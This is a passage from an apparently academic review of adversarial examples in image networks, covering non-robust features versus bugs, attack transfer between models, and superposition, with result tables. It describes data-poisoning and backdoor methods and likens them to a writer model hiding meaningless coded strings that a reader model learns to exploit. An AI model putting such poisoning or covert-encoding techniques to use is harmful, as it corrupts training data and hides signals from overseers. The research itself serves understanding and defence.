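| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Produces the same wrong label in a new network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, $L_\infty$ | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| With the ensemble term, $L_\infty$ | 98.6% | 0.8% |
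| Ordinary PGD, $L_2$ | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| With the ensemble term, $L_2$ | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The attack still works almost every time on its target but rarely on any other network. The new network was not one of the ten that the second term protected directly, so ten networks were evidently enough to represent others of the same design.

Nakkiran next repeated the experiment in which training images are relabelled by a fixed rule. If the trained model assigns ordinary test images to their true classes, this suggests that it learned from the perturbations, while assigning them to the classes given by the rule suggests that it learned from the visible shapes.

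| Perturbations in the training set | True class | Shifted class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, $L_\infty$ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| With the ensemble term, $L_\infty$ | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary PGD, $L_2$ | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| With the ensemble term, $L_2$ | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A score of 2.5% is well below the 10% expected from guessing, because the network has learned the shifted labels from the shapes. This leaves some doubt about whether the perturbations were empty, since a strong visible cue could have masked the effect of a weak invisible one. Random target labels remove this problem because the shapes are then unrelated to the labels. Crawford and colleagues built both versions. Networks trained on the new perturbations scored 7.8% with the fixed rule and 11.3% with random labels, compared with 33.4% and 62.0% for ordinary attacks. The 11.3% is the more convincing result, because nothing in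 the training set competed with the perturbations and the network still did little better than guessing.

The ordinary PGD rows also qualify the original finding. Under the $L_\infty$ limit, the network followed the shapes more often than the faint patterns, whereas in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues the network followed the faint patterns more often, by 43.7% to 16.2%. Which cue a network follows more often seems to depend on the size and type of the attack. Even so, the 23.7% score for the faint patterns is far higher than a network relying on shapes alone would get.

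Crawford and colleagues also flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured both kinds of adversarial example, as they had done with the training images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. The non-transferring ones kept it only 3.9% of the time, and in 85.7% of cases the attacked network returned to the correct label.

### How often ordinary attacks find bugs

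Nobody training a writer against a reader would add a training term that makes the text useless to every other reader, so it matters how often a search finds such errors without such a term. Crawford and colleagues call these errors "adversarial bugs" and measured what share of ordinary PGD's successes they make up.

They trained four copies of the attacked network from different random starts and averaged their outputs into a combined prediction $\tilde f$. For an original image $x_{src}$ and its altered version $x_{adv}$ they computed

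$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x_{src}) \,\|\, \tilde f(x_{adv})\right)}{\rho}.$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. The divisor $\rho$ is its average value for pairs of unaltered images from the two classes. A result near 1 means that the attack changes the copies' predictions as much as replacing a real dog with a real cat would, and a result near 0 means that it hardly changes them.

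The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10.

| Limit per pixel | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Most successful attacks on an ordinary network exploit bugs when the limit on the change to the image is tiny, but at a larger limit almost all of them change the image in a way that the other copies also respond to. This is probably because bugs are often closer to the original image, while the gradient mostly points along the features the network learned to use. The high percentages for the adversarially trained network are shares of far fewer successful attacks, since it still classified 61.6% of images correctly at a limit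 of 8/255.

The middle column suggests that bugs and brittle features are separate weaknesses. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low when the network's weights shift slightly, removed many of the bugs. But the average change needed to move the features was 0.38 in straight-line distance, the same as with ordinary training. Adversarial training raised it to 1.61.

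The four copies share their design and training data with the attacked network, so if every network of that design made the same mistake, $JS_\Delta$ would count it as a feature of the data. Comparing a language model with retrained copies of itself would have the same limitation. Crawford and colleagues say that bugs and features probably lie on a continuous spectrum, so the cut-off of 0.10 is a convenience.

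### Fragility without any fragile pattern in the data

Nakkiran also gave an example, using black and white squares, in which the data plainly contain no brittle features. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, with pixel values of −1 or +1. Every pixel then receives random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the images get the wrong label. A simple rule that classifies images as mostly bright or mostly dark withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel.

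He trained a standard network on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the training labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel could then reverse its classification of almost every test image. The wrong labels probably caused this, because to match them the network has to classify a few white squares as black even though they differ from their neighbours only in the noise. Its output therefore has to change sharply over tiny distances. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

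Real photographs are much more complicated than the squares, so the squares don't show how much of ordinary networks' vulnerability comes from memorised errors. But they do show that a network can be brittle without a brittle pattern in its data. Likewise, if a meaningless string changes a reader model's answers, the string need not correspond to anything in the world the model learned from.

Nakkiran made a more basic objection, that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous. He argued that for any robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. In the squares example, one robust rule is "white if the image is mostly bright". A second rule gives the same answer but reverses it if any pixel value exceeds 1.1 in magnitude. The noise never takes a pixel past 1.1, so the two rules always agree on real data. But a CIFAR-sized image has 3,072 pixel values,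 and the most extreme of them is almost always within 0.001 of the limit, so an attacker can reverse the second rule with a change of 0.001. The second rule is therefore a useful, non-robust feature by the definition, and one can construct a similar feature for practically any data.

This criticism of the definition seems right, and it goes further than Goh's mixtures of a robust signal with a fragile one. The definition allows any function, including functions that no network would ever learn. The objection applies less to the experiments, because they test what a trained network does learn. But if the definition includes only learnable features, it has to specify the learner, and "non-robust feature" then describes the learner as well as the data.

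### The reply, and what it leaves open

Engstrom and colleagues accepted that bugs exist alongside features, but replied that their main conclusion still holds, since fixing a model's errors will not remove the adversarial examples that come from features. They also thought the experiment strengthened their case. Nakkiran had set out to make examples that don't transfer, and a new network trained on them learned nothing. This fitted a trend that Engstrom, Ilyas and their co-authors had reported in their own paper, where the network designs that learned more from the altered images were also easier to fool with transferred attacks.

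The link is good evidence that usable features help attacks transfer, but an attack could also transfer without them. Networks of one design, trained on the same pictures, might share a mistake. An attack that exploited it would transfer among them, but a new network trained on the resulting examples would learn nothing true about horses. The ensemble term would remove these examples along with those that contain usable features, so the experiment can't show how many lacked such features.

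For a written artifact, one test measures whether a held-out reader responds to the text as it stands, and the other measures whether a new reader, trained on such texts, learns something that is also true elsewhere. In the earlier example, the writer marks weak pupils with one meaningless string and strong pupils with another. A new reader trained on this writer's summaries would soon learn the code and predict well from them, but it would learn nothing that helps with a teacher's notes, in which the strings never appear. The faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied do appear in ordinary photographs, so in this respect there is more reason to call them information than the strings.

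Nakkiran pointed out that this makes them more dangerous in one setting. If an attacker adds a faint horse pattern to every frog image in a training set and keeps the correct label "frog", a network that learns to associate the pattern with the label will call real horses "frogs". Because the labels are interchangeable, the original fixed-rule result implies the attacker could cause such shifted answers about 43.7% of the time. A person checking the training set would find nothing wrong with the images or the labels.

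### Testing features on other kinds of training

The vacuity objection leaves open which learners a feature must help to count as useful. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, proposed that a truly useful feature should work under several learning paradigms, or kinds of training objective. They were motivated by backdoor attacks, in which someone stamps a meaningless patch on the training images of one class. A classifier learns to rely on the patch, so a pattern can be useful for supervised classification without being meaningful.

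They compared four training paradigms. Supervised classification learns from labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal descriptions to two distorted copies of the same picture. Masked image modelling hides parts of a picture and trains the network to fill them in. A diffusion model learns to remove added noise. The last three are self-supervised, meaning they train without labels. To test what a self-supervised network has learned, researchers usually freeze it and train a linear classifier on its internal descriptions.

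For Li and colleagues, a feature is a filter $g$ that turns one image into another and keeps only some of its content. Let $f_T^{(g)}$ be the network that paradigm $T$ produces from the filtered images, and $p$ the linear classifier on top. The usefulness of $g$ under $T$ is the best accuracy that such a classifier can reach:

$$U(g,\mathcal{D},T) = \max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y\in\mathcal{D}}\; \mathbf{1}\left[p\left(f_T^{(g)}(x)\right) = y\right].$$

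Some paradigms do worse than others even on untouched images, so they divide this by $U(\mathcal{D},T)$, the accuracy the same paradigm reaches with nothing filtered out. Cross-paradigm usefulness is the lowest of the resulting ratios:

$$\min_{T}\; \frac{U(g,\mathcal{D},T)}{U(\mathcal{D},T)}.$$

For example, a paradigm that scores 80% from natural images and 60% from filtered ones has a ratio of 0.75. One paradigm with a low ratio gives the feature a low overall score.

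The filtered images came from Ilyas and colleagues' procedure, which copies the internal activations of an adversarially or normally trained network into unrelated pictures.

| Dataset | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.672 | 0.134 |

Under supervised learning, the non-robust features of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, had a ratio of 0.645. The reported score of 0.134 may be too high, because the score should be the minimum ratio and the paper also lists 0.074 for contrastive learning on the same images. Li and colleagues conclude that these features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts" and that people are right to see them as noise.

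Attacks followed the same pattern. Adversarial examples made on one supervised network transferred well to supervised networks with other architectures, but poorly to networks trained under other paradigms, such as contrastive learning, even when the architecture was the same. A held-out reader with a different architecture but the same kind of training may therefore be a weaker check than it appears.

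### How fair the comparison is

The low scores are partly due to a difference in how the two sets of images were made. For the robust images, Li and colleagues let the search change the starting picture without limit, so a picture labelled "horse" could end up looking like a horse. For the non-robust images, they capped the change at a distance of 0.5, so a "horse" might still look like a frog.

A supervised network can learn from the label that the frog is irrelevant. A masked image model has no label and is trained to fill in the missing parts of the frog, so its internal representations probably contain little information about a faint horse pattern. The result therefore shows only that label-free training tends to miss a weak pattern on top of an unrelated picture, not that the pattern contains no meaningful information.

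Tests in the opposite direction answer some of this worry. Li and colleagues also made non-robust images from the self-supervised networks, this time starting from random noise, so there was no frog to compete with the pattern. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%:

| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked images | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
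| Masked images | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
| Diffusion | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |

The contrastive features were very helpful to another contrastive network and of little use to anything else. So some of these patterns suit one kind of training, and supervised learning is evidently not the only paradigm with brittle features of its own. The result is less clear for masked image modelling, whose features helped a contrastive network almost as much as they helped one trained on masked images.

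The attacker's choice of objective also affects how sharply attacks divide by paradigm. In one test, a classifier had 78.51% accuracy with no attack, and an attack on the full contrastive objective lowered this only to 70.31%. Removing two components peculiar to contrastive training from the attack lowered accuracy to 59.76%. An even simpler attack, which just pushed the network's representation of the image away from that of the original, lowered it to 33.20%. Attacking the classification loss directly lowered it to 0.78%. Li and colleagues accept that the distinction between paradigms "is not absolute".

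They also challenged the other half of the original theory. Using a stronger set of attacks than PGD, with perturbations limited to 4/255, they found that a supervised network trained on robustified images kept only about 12% accuracy, and networks from the other paradigms kept almost none. They suggest that the data are not the only source of vulnerability. Crawford and colleagues, who saw brittle features return in their own version of this experiment, instead attribute the failure to how hard it is to put only robust features into a data set.

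### Does a feature have to work for every learner?

A pattern can predict the answer perfectly and still be useless to some learners. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives an example using handwritten 3s and 7s. The researchers trained a linear model, which takes a weighted sum of the pixels, and a quadratic model, which can also multiply pixels together. On the original digits, more than 60% of attacks transferred between the two models.

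They then altered two pixels in the centre of every image, giving them opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. The product of the two pixels therefore identified the digit every time, although neither pixel alone gave any information about it. The quadratic model relied on the product, while the linear model, which can't represent it, kept using the rest of the digit. Attacks on one model no longer transferred to the other.

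Li and colleagues measure a pattern's usefulness by taking the minimum over a set of learners. If that set included the linear model, the two-pixel pattern on its own would count as useless, even though researchers put it there and it predicts the digit perfectly. By the same reasoning, a Hungarian summary would be uninformative if one of its readers knew no Hungarian. The minimum helps show how widely a pattern can be used, but it doesn't measure whether the pattern carries information.

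Buckner (2020), a philosopher, argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that a feature can be useful to a learner without being a property of the thing observed. He thinks the choice between signal and noise leaves out by-products of the instrument. A lens flare in a photograph is a good guide to where the light source is, but there was no flare in the scene. He also describes a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight regularly gave him a visual migraine when he cycled through it. The zigzag pattern in his vision perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, but it was not a property of the trees.

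Some brittle features may be by-products of the method that detects them. Others may be real but usable only by some learners, like the colour contrasts in certain birds' plumage, which are obvious to birds with an extra type of colour receptor and invisible to people. Buckner suggests looking for the same feature with many different methods, as sociologists do when they don't fully trust any one survey. Agreement makes it less likely that the feature is a by-product of one method, but only if the methods differ in whatever produces the by-product, and researchers often don't know what that is. He also proposes intervening on the feature. Intervening on a by-product doesn't change the thing being studied, so a protein feature that lets chemists control how the protein folds is very unlikely to be a by-product.

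Networks trained with different objectives may not be as independent as the first of these methods requires. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) measured whether pairs of networks make errors on the same images more often than chance. Agreement between supervised and self-supervised networks was as high as agreement within each group, and neither group's errors resembled people's. A cue could therefore pass a test across training paradigms only because the networks share a bias.

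Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared a standard supervised network, ResNet-50, with dozens of others of similar accuracy on ordinary photographs from ImageNet. For each pair, they measured the share of images that exactly one network classified correctly. This share was 12.8% for a contrastive network trained on the same photographs, and about 10% to 15% for supervised networks with other architectures. Changing the training objective therefore made no more difference than changing the architecture, unlike in the attack experiments. Both results can be true, since networks may use similar cues on ordinary photographs and still be vulnerable to different small changes to those photographs.

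The largest difference, 23%, was with ALIGN, a contrastive network that was also trained on a different and much larger set of images. ResNet-50 scored 76.5% and ALIGN 75.5%, but their combined predictions scored 83.4%, so each must have used information that the other missed. A feature that helps only one kind of learner can evidently be useful, and discarding every feature that doesn't transfer between models would have lost some of that improvement.

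### Brittle parts of visible things

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suspected that many non-robust features are small pieces of things that people can see. If so, they are less separate from robust features than the discussion so far has implied. For example, a network might recognise a dog partly by the fine texture of its nose. The texture alone would look like noise, and a small change could erase it, but it is part of the dog and not an accident of the data set.

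To test this, the researchers trained networks on relabelled adversarial images, so that brittle features were the main thing to learn. They then tested the networks on robustified images, in which only robust features should predict the label. If brittle features were unrelated to robust ones, the networks should have done no better than chance. With random target labels, the networks scored between 21% and 23% on CIFAR-10. Some of that accuracy could have come from robust-feature leakage, so the researchers also used labels assigned by a fixed rule.

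The fixed-rule networks scored between 11.1% and 14.3%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet-9, a set of larger photographs in nine classes, they scored between 21.8% and 24.4%, about twice the rate expected from guessing. The ImageNet-9 result is reasonable evidence that at least some brittle features overlap with visible ones, especially because the fixed rule lowers the scores. This conclusion assumes that the robustified images contain no other brittle patterns, which is hard to guarantee because a gradient search made them.

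Springer and colleagues also found that robust features are more widely shared among networks. An ordinary network correctly classified 58.3% of CIFAR-10 test images rebuilt from another ordinary network's activations, and 79.9% of those rebuilt from the activations of a very slightly robust network.

Mouton and colleagues treat a pattern's unreadability as a side effect of brittleness, which shows up as noise when someone isolates the pattern from the image. A piece of a dog's nose, cut out and magnified, might look just as meaningless. If they are right, the fact that people can't read a pattern may be weak evidence about where it comes from.

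Texts could also mix the two. Suppose a summary says that a pupil forgets to carry when adding, and the reader predicts "wrong" largely because of the word "carry". The sentence is true, and any teacher could use it. But the reader's response is brittle, and a paraphrase without that word might remove the gain. That loss would not show that the summary contained no information.

### Brittle cues that mislead without an attacker

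In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang and colleagues found 2,140 unaltered photographs, 4.28% of the set, on which only the robust network was right, and they blamed brittle cues for the ordinary network's errors. That number needs a baseline, because even two ordinary networks make different errors. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared their ResNet-50 with a retrained copy of almost identical accuracy. Exactly one of the two was right on 8.5% of the images, so each was right alone on about 4.25%. Zhang and colleagues used the same architecture but did not compare two ordinary networks. A second ordinary network would probably have been right on about as many of the photographs that the first got wrong. The robust network is less accurate overall, at 70.4% against 76.15%, so one might have expected it to correct slightly fewer of the first network's errors. Still, the count alone is very weak evidence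 that robustness made the difference.

Their transplant experiment is more informative. They combined the fine detail from a photograph that had misled the ordinary network with the coarse content of one that both networks had classified correctly. If the detail could cause the error regardless of the coarse content, the combined image should have received the same wrong label. This happened in only 0.17% of random pairings, which is not far from chance with 1,000 classes. Recombining the two components of a single misleading photograph preserved the wrong label in 99.9% of cases, so the process of separating and recombining them had not destroyed the effect.

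Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine detail misleads the network only when it lines up with the rest of the same picture. The experiment can't fully rule out a simpler explanation, that the coarse content of the second photograph was strong enough to override any foreign detail, since the network could recognise 85.1% of such photographs from coarse content alone. Either way, a pattern that changes the network's answer in one picture may have no effect in another. Similarly, a suspicious phrase that has no effect when moved into a different summary could still be misleading in the original.

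## Why attacks on one image model also fool others

Images altered to fool one network often fool others trained separately, even though the effect of a brittle pattern can depend on both the picture and the network. Several explanations have been proposed, and they make different predictions. If attacks alter predictive patterns in the data, they should transfer best to networks that learn the same patterns. If they exploit how a network packs many concepts into limited space, they should transfer between networks that pack concepts in the same way, even when the altered pattern isn't predictive. Training for robustness may also leave networks sensitive to the same few parts of an image, in which case robust networks should share weaknesses that ordinary ones don't.

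### Networks that learn the same patterns

Ilyas and colleagues tested five architectures and found that those that learned more from altered pictures also tended to be easier to fool. They trained each architecture on the fixed-rule pictures, which contain attacks on a ResNet-50, and measured its accuracy on ordinary photographs. They then compared that accuracy with how often attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled normally trained networks of the same architecture.

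At Nakkiran's suggestion, they repeated the comparison with targeted attacks and found the same relationship. This result is more convincing because general damage to a picture is unlikely to produce one particular wrong label.

However, five architectures is a small sample, and those that resemble ResNet-50 might learn well from attacks on it and, for a separate reason, share its mistakes. Ilyas and colleagues claim only that transfer can arise from non-robust features.

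*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer between detectors depended strongly on what they had in common. A shared backbone, the general-purpose network on which a detector is built, mattered more for one type of attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another. So no single measure of similarity is likely to predict transfer for every attack.

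### Same mistakes and different mistakes

In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) studied whether an attack causes an error in a second network and, if so, which error. If an attack makes one network label a cat "dog", a second network may still label it "cat", make the same mistake, or make a different one, such as "frog".

On three datasets of small images with ten classes each, when an attack on one network also fooled a second, the second usually made the same mistake as the first. Across pairs of networks, the rate of these shared mistakes correlated with the overall transfer rate at above 0.99, partly because shared mistakes made up most of the transfer rate.

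*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) had already reported the effect on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. When an attack fooled two networks, the networks gave the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases, depending on the pair. Random wrong labels would match about 0.1% of the time, but networks don't pick wrong labels at random. Almost any damage to a picture of one breed of dog might make a network name a similar breed, so two networks could agree without responding to the same detail of the attack.

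Attacks that aim for a randomly chosen label largely avoid this problem. Waseda and colleagues designed such attacks against one network, using photographs of 100 aircraft models, and tested them on a second network with a different architecture. About 6% to 10% of the second network's errors matched the first's, compared with 1% by chance. Some of the effect specific to the chosen label evidently transferred, although most of the errors were still different.

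Nearly identical networks also made different mistakes on the same altered image. On one data set, about 20% of single-step targeted attacks caused a different mistake in a second network with the same architecture and initial weights as the attacked one. Larger changes to the image didn't reduce the rate. Waseda and colleagues suspected that one altered image can contain brittle patterns from two classes, and that the two networks weigh these patterns differently.

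To test this, they altered each CIFAR-10 image so that two networks would give it different random labels. This worked on more than 90% of the images. They then trained new networks on the altered images, using either the first network's wrong labels or the second's, and tested them on ordinary images.

| Attacked networks | Training labels | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | Those aimed at ResNet-18 | 51.3% | 53.9% |
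| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | Those aimed at VGG-16 | 10.2% | 71.0% |
| Two ResNet-18s with the same initial weights | Those aimed at the first | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| Two ResNet-18s with the same initial weights | Those aimed at the second | 59.2% | 58.9% |

In most cases, the new networks could learn from either set of labels, so the same images contained usable patterns for two classes at once. Some of the accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh found with random labels. The exception was a new ResNet-18 trained on the labels aimed at VGG-16. It learned essentially nothing, reaching 10.2% accuracy, while a new VGG-16 trained on the same labels reached 71.0%. Either only VGG-16 could use those patterns, or the ResNet-18 training run failed for some other reason.

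For texts meant to help, the rate at which models make the same mistake is the closer comparison, because a helpful text has to move every reader towards the same answer.

### Attacking several networks at once

Attacks towards a chosen label rarely transfer from a single ImageNet network. Liu and colleagues found a way to change this by attacking several networks together. For an image $x$ and a chosen label $t$, they searched for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

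$$-\log\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, J_i(x')_t\right) + \lambda\, d(x, x').$$

Here $J_i(x')_t$ is the probability that network $i$ gives to the chosen label, the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, and $d$ measures the size of the change. The experiment used 100 photographs and five networks, and each search left out one network. The table shows how often the omitted network gave the chosen label.

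| Held-out network | Attack on the best single network | Attack on the four others together |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% |

The joint attacks changed the images somewhat more, but single-network attacks that changed them about as much still transferred at most 5% of the time. Transfer was highest to the three ResNets, probably because the networks used to build the attack on each one always included the other two.

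A simple calculation suggests why attacking several networks helps. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks are almost perpendicular, so the best small step against one does little to another. Suppose all the gradients have length one and the cosine of the angle between any two is $\rho$. The average of $k$ of them then has a cosine with the gradient of a new network of

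$$\frac{\rho\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho}}.$$

If the gradients of any two networks have a cosine similarity of $\rho = 0.05$, the combined gradient's similarity to that of a network outside the ensemble is 0.05 when the ensemble has one network, 0.09 when it has four and 0.22 in the limit of very many. It rises because the parts specific to each network partly cancel out, while the shared part adds up. A search with many steps can use this alignment repeatedly. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a single step along the combined gradient was not enough to make other networks output the attacker's chosen label.

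This is the reverse of Nakkiran's method, which penalised any effect on other networks and so removed almost all transfer. It also weakens the attack on the original network. When Waseda and colleagues added a second network to an attack on a ResNet-18, the number of images that fooled the ResNet-18 fell from 4,586 to 3,012 out of 5,000, while the number that also caused the same mistake in a held-out VGG-16 rose from 426 to 842. Adding the second network shifted the search away from some patterns that worked only on the ResNet-18 and towards more widely shared ones.

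### Interference between features

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) traces the shared part of the gradient to how networks store what they have learned, so it need not come from a predictive pattern in the data. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. For example, a ResNet-18 scores 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers.

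In this work, a "feature" is a concept that the network represents, not just any function of the input. Suppose a layer assigns each feature $i$ a direction $v_i$ of length one. Its activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength $a_i$ of the feature, so $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. To find out how strongly feature $j$ is present, the network projects $h$ onto $v_j$:

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \left(v_j^\top v_i\right).$$

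The first term is the correct strength and the sum is interference from other features. There would be no interference if all the directions were perpendicular, but a space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 such directions. Few features are active at once on ordinary inputs, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many features slightly, in a combination that ordinary inputs don't contain.

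A network might represent four classes in only two dimensions, with "frog" opposite "ship" and "horse" opposite "truck", like the points of a compass. Evidence for one class then counts against its opposite. If a picture contains evidence of 0.8 for frog, 0.5 for horse, 0.2 for ship and 0.1 for truck, the network scores frog at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and horse at 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so it correctly classifies the picture as a frog.

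An attacker now lowers the evidence for frog and truck by 0.1 each and raises the evidence for horse and ship by 0.1 each. Frog still has the most evidence, at 0.7, but its score falls to 0.4 while the score for horse rises to 0.6. The network answers "horse", partly because the picture now contains a little more ship. The same change has other effects on networks that arrange the four classes differently:

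| Opposite classes | Highest scores before | Highest scores after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog and ship, horse and truck | Frog 0.6, horse 0.4 | Horse 0.6, frog 0.4 | Horse |
| Frog and horse, ship and truck | Frog 0.3, ship 0.1 | Ship 0.3, frog 0.1 | Ship |
| Frog and truck, horse and ship | Frog 0.7, horse 0.3 | Frog 0.7, horse 0.3 | Frog |

All three networks classify the original picture correctly. After the attack, one classifies it as a horse, another as a ship, and the third still classifies it correctly. So interference can cause networks to make the same mistake or different ones, and it offers an alternative to Waseda and colleagues' explanation.

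Stevinson and colleagues used an artificial task much like this one. Each input contains evidence for $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the input to $m$ numbers and then scores the classes. The researchers could recalculate the correct class after any change, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

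In such a network, the most efficient attack has an exact formula. Let $W_e$ be the matrix that compresses the input, and $w_c$ the direction the network uses to score class $c$. A change $\delta$ to the input raises the score of the target class $t$, relative to the source class $s$, by $(w_t - w_s)^\top W_e\,\delta$. For a change of fixed length, this is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as the vector that multiplies it:

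$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s).$$

After training, the network stores each class along nearly the same direction it uses to score that class. The attack therefore changes the evidence for each class $i$ in proportion to $w_i^\top(w_t - w_s)$. If all the directions were perpendicular, only the evidence for the source and target classes would change. With superposition, the attack also changes the evidence for unrelated classes, like the ship and the truck.

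The changes PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula. That isn't strong evidence on its own, because in a linear network the gradient PGD follows is built from the same vectors. A better test gave the network as many dimensions as classes, so that it could keep the classes perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

### When networks share the same geometry

Two networks can have very different internal activations and still be vulnerable to the same attacks. Suppose that every feature direction in one network is a rotated copy of the corresponding direction in the other, so that $v_i' = Qv_i$ with $Q^\top Q = I$. Then

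$$(v_i')^\top (v_t' - v_s') = v_i^\top Q^\top Q\,(v_t - v_s) = v_i^\top (v_t - v_s).$$

Rotating all the directions together, say by 30 degrees, doesn't change the best attack, because the attack depends only on the directions' lengths and the angles between them. Swapping the directions for "horse" and "ship" does change the best attack.

The data affects whether separately trained networks end up with the same angles. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks to fit seven classes into two dimensions, starting from different random weights, and varied how often evidence for different classes occurred together. Features that often occur together tend to settle where they interfere less with each other, so stronger correlations leave fewer possible arrangements.

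| Evidence in the training data | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| Independent for each class | 5% |
| Classes linked in pairs | 33% |
| Classes arranged in a ring, with neighbours often occurring together | 98% |

Even the networks in the first row had learned the same task from the same kind of data, so shared data alone was not enough for attacks to transfer. The data also had to force the networks into similar arrangements.

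### Evidence from image networks

To see whether the same thing happens with photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, with a narrow layer just before the final scores. For each successful attack, they compared how far the attack pushed each class's score with how much that class's direction overlapped with $w_t - w_s$, across all classes except the source and target. The overlap depends only on the network's final weights.

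On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the lists was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. The effect also appeared without a narrow layer. Stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, reduced the number of dimensions a CIFAR-10 network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Networks with a narrow layer also had similar patterns of overlap when trained from different random starts, which is necessary for attacks to transfer in this way.

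The high correlations follow partly from the geometry. An attack changes each class score by roughly the overlap between that class's direction and the shift in the last layer, and in two dimensions few other directions are available to the shift. Attacks still succeeded on the CIFAR-10 networks with ten dimensions, where the correlation was only 0.16, so interference between classes in the last layer can't explain much of the vulnerability there, although features may also interfere in earlier layers. The researchers tested three predictions on these networks, none of them about transfer. They conclude that superposition "suffices" to create vulnerability but don't claim it is necessary.

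Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition, and the networks generally became easier to attack. Vulnerability dipped when features settled into opposite pairs, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as the amount of superposition. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

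Gorton and Lewis could not directly control superposition in a full-sized ResNet-18, so they could test only how robustness affects superposition. They used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a network's activations from a few active features at a time. The autoencoders did this better on more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But the result also fits the explanation from Ilyas and colleagues, because a network that dropped brittle features during adversarial training would leave less to rebuild.

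*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks on the pixels transferred between ResNet-18 classifiers, but attacks on internal activations mostly didn't, with occasional exceptions in the first layer. This too would be explained if the networks were rotated copies of each other internally, because a change to the pixels would have the same effect on both, but an attack vector computed for the inside of one would point in the wrong direction in the other. But the result is just as likely if the networks have unrelated internals and only respond to the same patterns in the pixels.

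### Weaknesses that robust networks share

Training networks to resist attacks seems to make their remaining weaknesses more alike. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, compared four ordinary ImageNet classifiers with four adversarially trained ones. For every pixel, they recorded whether a small change would noticeably affect the loss and in which direction. The maps of adversarially trained networks overlapped, even across architectures, and concentrated on meaningful parts of the image. Maps from two ordinary networks, or from an ordinary and an adversarially trained one, had almost nothing in common. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) similarly attributes transfer between adversarially trained networks to their use of the same visible features, which the attacks disrupt.

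The transfer rates were low. With changes of at most 4/255 per pixel, attacks on one robust classifier fooled another 5.8% of the time on average. Attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary networks 2.8% of the time. But robust networks are hard to fool, and even direct attacks on them succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time. Transferred attacks between them were about 10% to 32% as successful as direct ones, depending on the pair. Sharing an architecture didn't have the same effect. Attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 0.4% of the time, and attacks in the other direction succeeded 5.6% of the time.

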